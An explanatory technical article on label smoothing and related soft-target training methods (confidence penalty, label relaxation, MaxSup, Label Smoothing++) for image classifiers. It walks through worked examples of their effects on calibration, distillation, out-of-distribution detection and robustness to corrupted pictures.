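# Label smoothing, mixup, CutMix and MixCut: softened training targets and out-of-distribution robustness

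## Overconfident classifiers and the different meanings of out-of-distribution performance

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "dog". It learns from training data, which are pictures that people have already labelled. It gives every class a probability, and the largest of these serves as its confidence in its answer. This confidence often fails to drop when the answer is likely to be wrong, which makes it less useful. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits, and it classified the noise as digits with an average confidence of 91%.

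Label smoothing, mixup, CutMix and MixCut soften the labels used to train a classifier. Label smoothing moves a small share of the target probability from the correct class to all the classes. Mixup averages two pictures and their labels. CutMix pastes a rectangle of one picture into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to area. MixCut, a 2024 method, applies mixup and then erases a square from the result. Many researchers have studied whether networks trained in these ways perform better on out-of-distribution data, meaning data unlike the training data. The answer depends on which ability is measured, because the literature uses "out-of-distribution performance" to refer to several.

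### How training produces overconfidence

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a raw score, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every probability positive, and the division makes them sum to one. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the gaps between logits matter. If one class's logit is one unit higher than another's, its probability is about 2.7 times as large. If the gap is ten units, its probability is about 22,000 times as large. Small changes in the logits can therefore change the probabilities a great deal, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out.

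During training the network's probabilities are compared with a target. The usual target is a hard label: probability 1 on the correct class and 0 on the rest. The comparison uses the cross-entropy loss, where $y_k$ is the target for class $k$ and the logarithm is the natural one:

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k \log p_k$$

With a hard label, every term but one vanishes, and the loss is $-\log p_c$, where $c$ is the correct class. Suppose the picture shows a cat and the logits for cat, dog and horse are 2, 1 and 0. The table shows the effect of doubling the logits twice.

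| Logits (cat, dog, horse) | Probability of cat | Loss | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.408 | 0.832 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.867 | 0.143 | 0.441 |
| 8, 4, 0 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.093 |
| 16, 8, 0 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.003 |

The answer is already right in the top row, yet the loss falls more than a thousandfold by the bottom one. Writing the loss in terms of gaps makes the reason plain:

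$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq c} e^{-(z_c - z_j)}\Big)$$

Widening a gap always shrinks the sum, but no finite gap brings it to zero. Networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to logit $k$ is $p_k - y_k$. For the cat logit, that slope is −0.335 in the top row and about −0.0003 in the bottom row. It gets closer to zero but stays negative, so training keeps pushing the cat logit up. *Class Adaptive Network Calibration* (2022) attributes overconfidence to this unreachable minimum, because training drives the probabilities towards 0 and 1 even after the classification error has reached zero.

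Stopping training early is not an obvious cure, because further training can improve the classifier's answers. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that when a flat boundary can separate the training classes, gradient descent on a linear classifier slowly turns its boundary towards the one with the widest margin. This continues long after the training error reaches zero, and it can help even while the loss on held-out data rises. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar effect in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour pictures in 100 classes. Late in training, the network overfitted the loss and its probabilities got worse, while its error on test pictures fell from 29% to 27%.

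With unlimited data, cross-entropy loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the true ones. If 100 people labelled the same blurry picture and 30 chose "dog", the best output for "dog" would be 0.3. But a typical training set has only one label per picture, and a large network can fit each label individually, so it lowers the loss by moving the probability of each label towards 1.

Not every network is overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported that some families of networks were highly accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that the more recent ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA networks were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures. They did not isolate the cause, but they list heavy data augmentation and regularisation among the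 possible causes. Methods that lower confidence have little benefit for a network that is already underconfident.

### Some terms for what training does

The last column of the table, entropy, measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. For three classes, the maximum is about 1.10.

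Empirical risk minimisation is the standard training recipe: choose the network $f$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples,

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Ideally, training would minimise the expected loss over all the pictures the network might meet, which the average loss over the training set approximates. Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *RegMixup*, describe this approximation as replacing the true distribution with $n$ isolated points. Vicinal risk minimisation instead replaces each point with a small cloud of nearby examples. Data augmentation, training on altered copies of the pictures such as crops and mirror images, is one way to sample from these clouds.

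Regularisation, a looser term, covers changes to training that keep a network from fitting its training data as closely as it could, with the aim of improving results on new data. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, is a common example, and Guo and colleagues found that using less of it made calibration worse. Chun, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods*, list label smoothing under "label perturbation". They list mixup and CutMix both there and under input augmentation, because both change the image as well as the label. Any benefit from mixup may therefore not come from the softer label.

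### Four abilities with one name

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) calls test data out-of-distribution whenever the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs from the one in training. This definition covers both a foggy photograph of a cat and a photograph of an aeroplane given to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs, although a good classifier should handle the two quite differently.

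**Accuracy under covariate shift.** In a covariate shift the inputs change and the correct label for any given input stays the same. Fog on the cat photograph is an example, and the desired result is still "cat". The standard test comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Their ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, snow and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation pictures at five levels of severity. Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network that serves as a yardstick. For a corruption $c$ and severities $s$, with $E$ the error rate, the corruption error is

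$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a widely used network, has a corruption error of 66% in fog, meaning about two-thirds of AlexNet's error rate, and 89% under frosted-glass blur. Its mCE is 76.7%. A network can have a lower mCE simply because it makes fewer mistakes on all pictures, including clean ones, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also compute a relative version that first subtracts the error on clean pictures. By that measure they found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet. Not every paper measures error relative to AlexNet's. On the CIFAR-100 version of the test, Chun and colleagues average the plain error over all 75 corruptions, so their figure can't be compared with an mCE.

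**Accuracy when a spurious cue fails or the domain is new.** A spurious cue predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing cut-out birds on new backgrounds. In the training pictures, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land; only 56 of the 4,795 show a waterbird on land. A network can therefore do well in training by learning the background. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the groups of test pictures defined by bird type and background. Ordinary training gave 97.3% accuracy on average but only 60.0% in the worst group. Worst-group accuracy remains the primary measure in recent work such as *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), which also reports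 the average.

A new domain, such as tissue slides from a laboratory that stains them differently, poses a similar problem without ready-made groups, and performance is usually measured by accuracy on the new domain. Many domain changes are also covariate shifts, but they deserve separate treatment because they are difficult for a different reason. Blur removes information from an image, whereas a photo of a landbird over a lake can be sharp but have a background that is evidence for the wrong answer.

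**Calibration under shift.** A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Suppose a hospital replaces its mammography scanner and a classifier's accuracy drops from 90% to 75%. If its average confidence drops to 75% as well, doctors at least have an honest number to work with. If it stays at 90%, they do not. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

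$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions. Sixty have an average confidence of 0.95, and 54 of those are right, an accuracy of 0.90. The other 40 have an average confidence of 0.70, and 22 are right, an accuracy of 0.55. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the predictions, which here is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09.

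ECE depends on the choice of bins and is unreliable on small test sets, as Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) note in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* It also ignores the direction of the error, so an underconfident network and an overconfident one can get the same score. Nor does it measure how useful a classifier is. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that guesses at random and always gives a confidence of 10% has an ECE close to zero. Good calibration on familiar data also does not guarantee good calibration under shift, which is why Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, built an early large benchmark that tracks both accuracy and calibration as the data change.

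**Out-of-distribution detection** means rejecting inputs that belong to none of the training classes, such as an aeroplane shown to a cat-and-dog classifier. A detector gives each input a score, often the classifier's confidence, and rejects inputs that score below a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all possible thresholds. It is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other common measure is the false-positive rate at 95% recall, where lower is better. *In or Out?* (2023) defines it as the fraction of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

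AUROC depends only on how examples rank by confidence. The digit classifier that gave random noise an average confidence of 91% still separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because it gave most real digits even higher confidence.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to using confidence to detect out-of-distribution inputs, because confidence reflects uncertainty about which known class is right, not about whether the input is familiar. A photograph of a cat and a dog together may be entirely familiar yet have no single correct label, and a classifier may confidently label an aeroplane "dog" because it shares the features that separate dogs from cats.

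Researchers also disagree about which covariate shifts a classifier should handle and which a detector should flag. Some want classifiers to handle all of them and detectors to flag only new classes. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some covariate shifts damage an input so badly that the system should discard the prediction, and that there is no agreed line between harmless shifts and ruinous ones. One paper can therefore use a damaged X-ray to test accuracy while another treats the same image as an input to reject. The two goals conflict because, as Li and colleagues observe, designers build networks and choose augmentations to keep such changes from affecting the output.

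### Adversarial robustness is something else

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the pixels, often invisible to people, that an attacker computes in order to make a particular network fail. So much research has concerned these attacks that "robustness" on its own often means resistance to them. Hendrycks and Dietterich separate the two with a pair of formulas. Corruption robustness is an average over corruptions $c$ from some set $C$, and adversarial robustness is a minimum over perturbations $\delta$ smaller than a budget $b$:

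$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[P(f(c(x)) = y)\big] \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P(f(x+\delta) = y)$$

Adversarial attacks are designed to exploit a network's weaknesses, while corruptions such as fog are not, so gains against attacks may not carry over to corruptions. In CIFAR-100 tests by Chun and colleagues, a defence called adversarial logit pairing cut the error under attack from 84.2% to 51.3%, but the error on corrupted pictures rose from 45.1% to 50.0%. The error on clean pictures also rose, from 16.5% to 24.8%, so the damage was not specific to corruptions.

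### Better on one measure, worse on another

Two hypothetical classifiers show how easily the measures can give different results. Each gives a confidence for eight pictures. Four are from classes it was trained on, and it gets three of these right. The other four are from classes it never saw in training.

| | Sharp classifier | Soft classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence, familiar pictures | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 | 0.78, 0.76, 0.74, 0.72 |
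| Confidence, unfamiliar pictures | 0.965, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90 | 0.77, 0.75, 0.73, 0.71 |
| ECE on familiar pictures (ten equal bins) | 0.225 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| False-positive rate at 95% recall | 25% | 75% |

The soft classifier has an average confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.75, so its calibration error is zero. The sharp one is badly overconfident, but it is better at ranking familiar pictures above unfamiliar ones. Of the 16 possible pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar picture, the familiar one scores higher in 15 for the sharp classifier and in only 10 for the soft one. (With four familiar pictures, accepting 95% of them means accepting all four.) Lower confidence alone did not cause the soft classifier's worse ranking. If it had squeezed the sharp one's scores into a lower range and kept their order, its AUROC would have stayed at 0.94.

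In practice, a method can also improve calibration while making detection worse. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) found in *PixMix* that mixup on CIFAR-100 cut calibration error from 31.2% to 13.0% but lowered detection AUROC from 77.7% to 71.7%.

### What "injecting uncertainty" means

In this literature, injecting uncertainty means softening the targets a network is trained to predict. With a hard label for a cat image, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the cat logit and the others widens. If the target is instead 0.90 for cat and 0.05 for each of the other two classes, the loss is lowest when the softmax output equals those three numbers, which finite logits can achieve.

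Measuring what a network does not know is a separate undertaking. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, set out the usual distinction. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data and would remain even if one knew the true probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the learner's lack of knowledge. To estimate the epistemic part, researchers commonly train several networks and see how far they disagree. With $\Theta$ standing for the choice of network and $\mathcal{I}$ for mutual information, Li and colleagues write the split as

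$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_{\Theta}[p(y \mid x, \Theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\Theta}\big[H(p(y \mid x, \Theta))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{I}(Y;\Theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

If one network gives a picture probability 1 of being a cat and another gives it probability 1 of being a dog, their average is 50–50 and all of the uncertainty is epistemic. If both networks give 50–50, the average is the same but all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. A softened target increases the aleatoric term by raising the entropy of each network's output, and it can do so without making the networks disagree more. Label smoothing also gives a sharp photograph of a cat and a barely recognisable one the same target, so the target carries no information about which is harder to classify.

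## Label smoothing

Label smoothing mixes the hard label with the uniform distribution over all $K$ classes, which gets a share ε called the smoothing strength. If $y_k$ is the hard label for class $k$, the new target is

$$q_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,y_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the correct class gets 0.91 and each of the other nine gets 0.01. With 1,000 classes, the correct class gets 0.9001 and each of the others gets 0.0001. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015) introduced the formula in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*. They also explained the target as the probability of ending up with each label if you keep the given label with probability 1 − ε and otherwise draw one at random from all $K$. They used ε = 0.1, and Hofman and colleagues still use that value in their 2026 benchmark.

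### The loss and its minimum

Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the smoothed loss splits into two parts:

$$L_{\text{LS}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \log p_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,(-\log p_c) + \varepsilon\left(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k\right)$$

The first part is the ordinary hard-label loss, slightly scaled down. The second is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution $u$ and the network's output. It equals $D_{\text{KL}}(u\,\|\,p) + \log K$, where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

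$$D_{\text{KL}}(a\,\|\,b) = \sum_k a_k \log\frac{a_k}{b_k}$$

measures how far distribution $b$ is from distribution $a$ and is zero only when they match. Since $\log K$ is a constant, the second part pulls the output towards the uniform distribution with weight ε.

The whole loss is lowest when the output equals the target, so the best gap between the logits of the correct class $c$ and any other class $j$ is

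$$z_c - z_j = \ln\frac{q_c}{q_j} = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/K}{\varepsilon/K} = \ln\left(1+\frac{K(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

For ε = 0.1, the gap between the correct class's logit and each wrong class's logit is ln 91, or about 4.51, with ten classes and ln 9,001, or about 9.11, with 1,000. The gap grows with the number of classes because each wrong class gets a smaller share of ε. It is the same for every wrong class, so at the minimum of the loss a picture of a cat gets the same logit for "dog" as for "lorry".

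The next table shows the loss for ten classes and ε = 0.1 when all nine wrong logits are equal.

| Gap | Probability of correct class | Hard-label loss | Smoothed loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.451 | 0.797 | 0.977 |
| 4.51 | 0.910 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| 7 | 0.992 | 0.008 | 0.638 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 | 0.900 |

Unlike the hard-label loss, the smoothed loss reaches a minimum at a logit gap of 4.51 and then rises by about 0.09 for every extra unit. That minimum is the entropy of the target, here 0.500, so the loss never reaches zero. A higher training loss under label smoothing therefore does not mean a worse network.

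The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is still output minus target:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{LS}}}{\partial z_c} = p_c - \left(1-\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon}{K}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{LS}}}{\partial z_j} = p_j - \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

Suppose a ten-class network assigns probability 0.99 to the correct class. With a hard label, the slope of the loss with respect to that class's logit is −0.01, so gradient descent raises the logit. With smoothing at ε = 0.1, the slope is +0.08, so gradient descent lowers the logit, and it raises the logit of any wrong class whose probability is below 0.01. In general, smoothing adds ε(1 − 1/K) to the hard-label slope for the correct class and subtracts ε/K from the slope for every other class. These amounts are the same whatever the network predicts, including when it is wrong.

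*The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026), a theoretical study of linear classifiers, treats two-class label smoothing as one of a family of losses that add a symmetric convex penalty on the logit to cross-entropy. For label smoothing, the penalty on a logit $z$ is $\log(2 + 2\cosh z)$, which is smallest at zero and grows almost linearly with $|z|$ when $|z|$ is large. This penalty acts on each example separately, whereas weight decay, an older form of regularization, limits the weights that all examples share.

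In *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026) study a still simpler setting, a linear classifier trained with squared error on labels of −1 and +1. Smoothing multiplies the solution by 1 − ε, so every score shrinks by the same factor and none changes sign. The classifier becomes less confident but gives the same answers. They caution that equivalences of this kind may not hold for other losses or for nonlinear models, and smoothing does change the answers of deep networks trained with cross-entropy.

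### The first results

Szegedy and colleagues wanted a finite gap for two reasons. A network that gives every training label full probability may overfit, and one with very large gaps adapts slowly because the slope on any logit lies between −1 and 1. They tested smoothing on ImageNet with the Inception-v2 network. Top-1 error, the share of pictures for which the network's first choice is wrong, fell from 23.1% to 22.8%. Top-5 error, which counts a miss only when the correct class is absent from the five best guesses, fell from 6.3% to 6.1%. The next change in the same series, which replaced one layer of large filters with smaller ones, cut top-1 error by a further 1.2 points. Smoothing therefore gave a modest improvement for little extra computation on pictures similar to the training data, and these experiments did not test other kinds of pictures.

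### Close relatives

**The confidence penalty.** Szegedy and colleagues mentioned that one could penalise low entropy directly, but did not try it. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, did. Their loss, with a strength β, is

$$L = -\log p_c - \beta H(p)$$

Since $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,u) = \log K - H(p)$, this is the hard-label loss plus a pull towards the uniform distribution, as in label smoothing, but with the arguments of the KL divergence swapped, which changes how much small probabilities matter. Pereyra and colleagues give the example of a network that is shown a BMW and assigns "Audi" a probability of 10⁻³ and "carrot" 10⁻⁹. With ten classes, carrot contributes about 2.07 to the uniform cross-entropy in label smoothing, three times as much as Audi, and smoothing pushes both probabilities up towards 0.01.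 The entropy formula weights each class by its own probability, so carrot contributes only about 2 × 10⁻⁸ and its logit hardly moves. Both losses have a minimum at which all wrong classes are equally likely, but the confidence penalty barely pushes classes towards it if their probability is already tiny.

In their test on CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, a densely connected network trained without data augmentation had an error of 7.04% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Adding label smoothing reduced the error to 6.89%, and adding the confidence penalty instead reduced it to 6.77%. With augmentation, neither the confidence penalty nor other regularisation such as dropout improved the results.

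**Label relaxation.** Smoothing biases the probabilities that the network learns. With unlimited data, the best output for a class is no longer its true probability but (1 − ε) times that probability plus ε/K. For the blurry picture that 30 of 100 people called a dog, the ideal output for "dog" falls from 0.30 to 0.28 with ten classes, and a class that nobody chose rises from 0 to 0.01. Lienen and Hüllermeier (2021), in *From Label Smoothing to Label Relaxation*, object that the smoothed target is an arbitrary guess at the true distribution, and that it penalises a network for confidence that may be justified. They replace the single target with a set of acceptable ones:

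$$Q = \Big\{\,q : \sum_{k \neq c} q_k \le \varepsilon \Big\}$$

Label relaxation assigns zero loss to any output that gives the correct class a probability of at least 1 − ε. For any other output, the loss is its KL divergence from the nearest distribution that meets this condition. Suppose ε = 0.1, the correct class is cat, and the network gives cat, dog and horse probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The nearest acceptable distribution is 0.90, 0.083 and 0.017, which keeps dog five times as likely as horse, whereas label smoothing would pull both towards the same value. In the paper's image experiments, relaxation was competitive with smoothing on accuracy and better on calibration. However, relaxation does not discourage the network from going further above 0.90, since probabilities of 0.91 and 0.9999 for the correct class both give zero loss.

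**Random label noise.** *DisturbLabel* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2016) replaces some labels with random ones, chosen again at every training step. Because cross-entropy is linear in the target, the average loss over these choices is the smoothed loss. Label smoothing uses this average directly, without the extra randomness. In a language-modelling test by Pereyra and colleagues, label smoothing reached a perplexity of 76.6, against 77.7 for random label noise (lower is better).

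A large network can memorise label errors that stay the same throughout training. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020) show in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?* that smoothing is related to established methods for correcting the loss when labels are wrong, even though it amounts to adding symmetric noise to labels that are already noisy.

**Distillation.** In knowledge distillation, a small "student" network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". These probabilities are also soft targets, but unlike smoothed labels, they can differ between pictures of the same class. A teacher might give one cat a 5% chance of being a dog and another cat 0.1%, and the student learns from the difference. How training the teacher on smoothed labels affects distillation became one of the main disputes about label smoothing.

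### Tight clusters, better calibration and worse teachers

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, looked at how smoothing changes the inside of a network. The layer before the logits turns each picture into a list of numbers, its feature vector $x$. Each class $k$ has a weight vector $w_k$, which they call a template, and its logit is the inner product $x^\top w_k$. The squared distance from a picture to a template is

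$$\|x - w_k\|^2 = x^\top x - 2x^\top w_k + w_k^\top w_k$$

The first term is the same for every class, and the last usually varies little between classes, so a high logit means the picture lies close to the template. Label smoothing trains the model toward one fixed gap between the correct logit and each of the others, which means placing each picture near its own template and equally far from the rest.

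To check this, they took three classes at a time and projected the feature vectors onto the plane through the three templates. They did so for AlexNet on CIFAR-10, a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and Inception-v4 on ImageNet. With hard labels, the classes formed broad clusters. With ε = 0.1, the clusters were much tighter and sat at the corners of a regular triangle. The clusters tightened whether or not accuracy improved. Accuracy went from 86.8% to 86.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.1% to 72.7% on CIFAR-100, and stayed at 80.9% on ImageNet. One of the ImageNet trios was toy poodles, miniature poodles and tench (a fish). With hard labels, the images spread continuously between the poodles and the tench, so a poodle's position partly reflected how much it resembled a particular tench. Smoothing removed almost all of that information.

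They then measured calibration and compared smoothing with temperature scaling, which divides all of a trained network's logits by one number chosen to make its confidence more accurate. The table gives the expected calibration error.

| Task | Hard labels | Hard labels and temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 0.024 (ε = 0.05) |
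| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 0.071 | 0.022 | 0.035 (ε = 0.1) |
| English–German translation, Transformer | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.019 (ε = 0.1) |

Smoothing removed at least half of the calibration error in each case, but temperature scaling removed slightly more without changing the network's features or answers. Müller and colleagues were surprised that such tight clusters could go with good calibration. Their projections suggest that this is possible because the clusters are tight for training pictures, while new pictures from the same source spread out from them towards the centre, giving a full range of confidences.

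Label smoothing made networks worse teachers. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a teacher trained with hard labels and dropout had an error of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing instead of dropout had a lower error, 0.59%, but its student had a higher one, 0.91%. Because the two teachers also differed in dropout, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing. A test on CIFAR-10 varied only the targets, with ε from 0 to 0.75. The teacher was a ResNet-56, and the student was an AlexNet that saw only the teacher's outputs. Smoothing improved the teacher's accuracy up to ε = 0.6, but students of smoothed teachers did no better, and sometimes did worse, than an AlexNet trained directly on smoothed labels. Students of the hard-label teacher beat both. Müller and colleagues attribute this to the clusters, because if every cat lies at the same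 distance from "dog", the teacher's outputs add little to the labels. They also estimated how much information the gap between two logits carries about which training picture produced it. Late in training, the estimate for smoothed networks fell close to one bit, which is just enough to tell which of two classes the picture belongs to.

Later work disputes how general the harm is. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) repeats the projections and points to a benefit for similar classes, whose clusters move further apart as they tighten and so become easier to distinguish. The results in *Label Smoothing++* (Chhabra, Venkateswara and Li, 2025) mostly support this. For six of seven teacher–student pairs on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, students of smoothed teachers were 0.02 to 1.06 points more accurate than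 students of hard-label teachers. In the seventh pair, the smoothed teacher's student was 0.81 points less accurate. Smoothing does discard information about how individual pictures differ, but whether this makes a student less accurate depends on the networks and the data.

### When the prediction is wrong

The constant that smoothing adds to the slope on the correct logit makes sense for a network that is right and too confident. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, examine what it does when the network is wrong. Written in logits, the smoothed loss is the hard-label loss plus

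$$\varepsilon\,(z_c - \bar z)$$

where $\bar z$ is the average of all $K$ logits. They split this addition according to whether the other logits lie below or above the correct one:

$$\varepsilon\,(z_c - \bar z) = \underbrace{\frac{\varepsilon}{K}\sum_{z_m < z_c}(z_c - z_m)}_{\text{restrains confidence}} + \underbrace{\frac{\varepsilon}{K}\sum_{z_n > z_c}(z_c - z_n)}_{\text{reinforces errors}}$$

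The second sum is empty when the network is right. When it is wrong, the sum is negative, and it falls further as the mistaken class pulls ahead, so this part of the loss rewards a bigger mistake. Their method, Max Suppression or MaxSup, replaces the correct logit in the addition with the highest one:

$$\varepsilon\,(z_{\max} - \bar z)$$

Suppose a network classifies a picture of a cat, with three possible classes and ε = 0.1. In the first case it is right, with logits of 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse. In the second, the cat and dog logits are swapped, so it predicts dog.

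| Addition to the hard-label loss | Right: cat 4, dog 1, horse 0 | Wrong: cat 1, dog 4, horse 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Term that restrains confidence | 0.233 | 0.033 |
| Term that reinforces errors | 0 | −0.100 |
| Label smoothing, total | 0.233 | −0.067 |
| MaxSup | 0.233 | 0.233 |

Label smoothing and MaxSup apply the same penalty when the network's prediction is correct. When it is wrong, label smoothing slightly reduces the loss, while MaxSup adds the full penalty. The slopes for the wrong prediction show how much this difference affects training, because gradient descent raises a logit with a negative slope and lowers one with a positive slope.

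| Slope of the whole loss | Cat (correct) | Dog (predicted) | Horse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard label | −0.953 | 0.936 | 0.017 |
| Label smoothing | −0.887 | 0.903 | −0.016 |
| MaxSup | −0.987 | 1.003 | −0.016 |

All three losses correct the mistake. Compared with a hard label, smoothing's correction is slightly weaker, by 7% on the cat logit and 4% on the dog logit, and MaxSup's is slightly stronger. "Reinforces errors" therefore accurately describes one term of the smoothing loss, but not the loss as a whole.

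Zhou and colleagues tested the terms separately by training DeiT-Small, a transformer network, on ImageNet without mixup or CutMix. Accuracy was 74.21% with hard labels and 75.91% with label smoothing. The error-reinforcing term alone reduced accuracy to 73.63%, below the hard-label result, which confirms that the term is harmful. The restraining term alone gave 75.98%, only 0.07 points better than ordinary smoothing and well within the variation between training runs. MaxSup reached 76.12%. Most of the benefit of both methods comes from restraining confidence, and dropping the harmful term adds little unless the method also restrains the mistaken logit, as MaxSup does.

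Their wider comparisons include some measures on which label smoothing does worse than hard labels.

| Measure | Hard labels | Label smoothing | MaxSup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet accuracy, ResNet-50 | 76.41% | 76.91% | 77.69% |
| ImageNet accuracy, DeiT-Small | 74.39% | 76.08% | 76.49% |
| Spread of features within a class, ResNet-50 | 0.331 | 0.254 | 0.300 |
| Transfer accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 91.74% | 90.14% | 91.00% |
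| Transfer accuracy, CUB (bird species) | 70.21% | 64.50% | 67.29% |
| Error on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures | 35.4% | 35.9% | 36.2% |

Transfer accuracy measures how useful a network's features are for a new task. The features stay fixed, and only a simple linear classifier on top of them learns the new classes. Label smoothing lowers transfer accuracy on bird species by nearly six points. MaxSup recovers about half of that, in line with the wider spread of its features, but hard labels remain better on five of the six datasets in this comparison. The figures for corrupted pictures are too close to separate the methods, because results varied by 1.5 to 6.4 points across set-ups. MaxSup improves on label smoothing for accuracy on familiar data, but it has not made networks more accurate on damaged pictures. Its focus on mistakes is also relevant to rejecting likely errors, which networks do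 less well after ordinary smoothing.

### Recent variants

Standard smoothing treats all wrong classes alike, all pictures alike and each picture in isolation. Three recent methods each drop one of these restrictions.

Label Smoothing++, by Chhabra and colleagues, learns how to divide the share ε among the wrong classes. The target for a picture of class $c$ is

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,y + \varepsilon\,C_c$$

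where $C_c$ is a list of probabilities for the wrong classes. The correct class always keeps exactly 1 − ε. Each list starts out uniform and changes during training, and on CIFAR-10 the one for "dog" came to favour "cat". Learning a target in this way carries a risk, because ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when all of the share ε goes to the single most likely wrong class. Chhabra and colleagues avoid this by training the network on $H(q, p)$, the cross-entropy of its output against the target, while the lists learn from $H(p, q)$, in which the roles are reversed. Neither loss updates the other's parameters.

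On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 scored 75.87% with hard labels, 77.26% with label smoothing and 79.33% with Label Smoothing++. Similarity between classes explains only part of this gain, because accuracy was still 78.95% when the lists were trained with ordinary cross-entropy, which made them collapse towards a single class. The margin was smaller on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where the Label Smoothing++ paper reports its own runs of every method with the same set-up. There a ResNet-50 scored 83.96% with hard labels, 84.58% with label smoothing and 85.06% with Label Smoothing++. As in ordinary smoothing, all pictures of a class still share one target.

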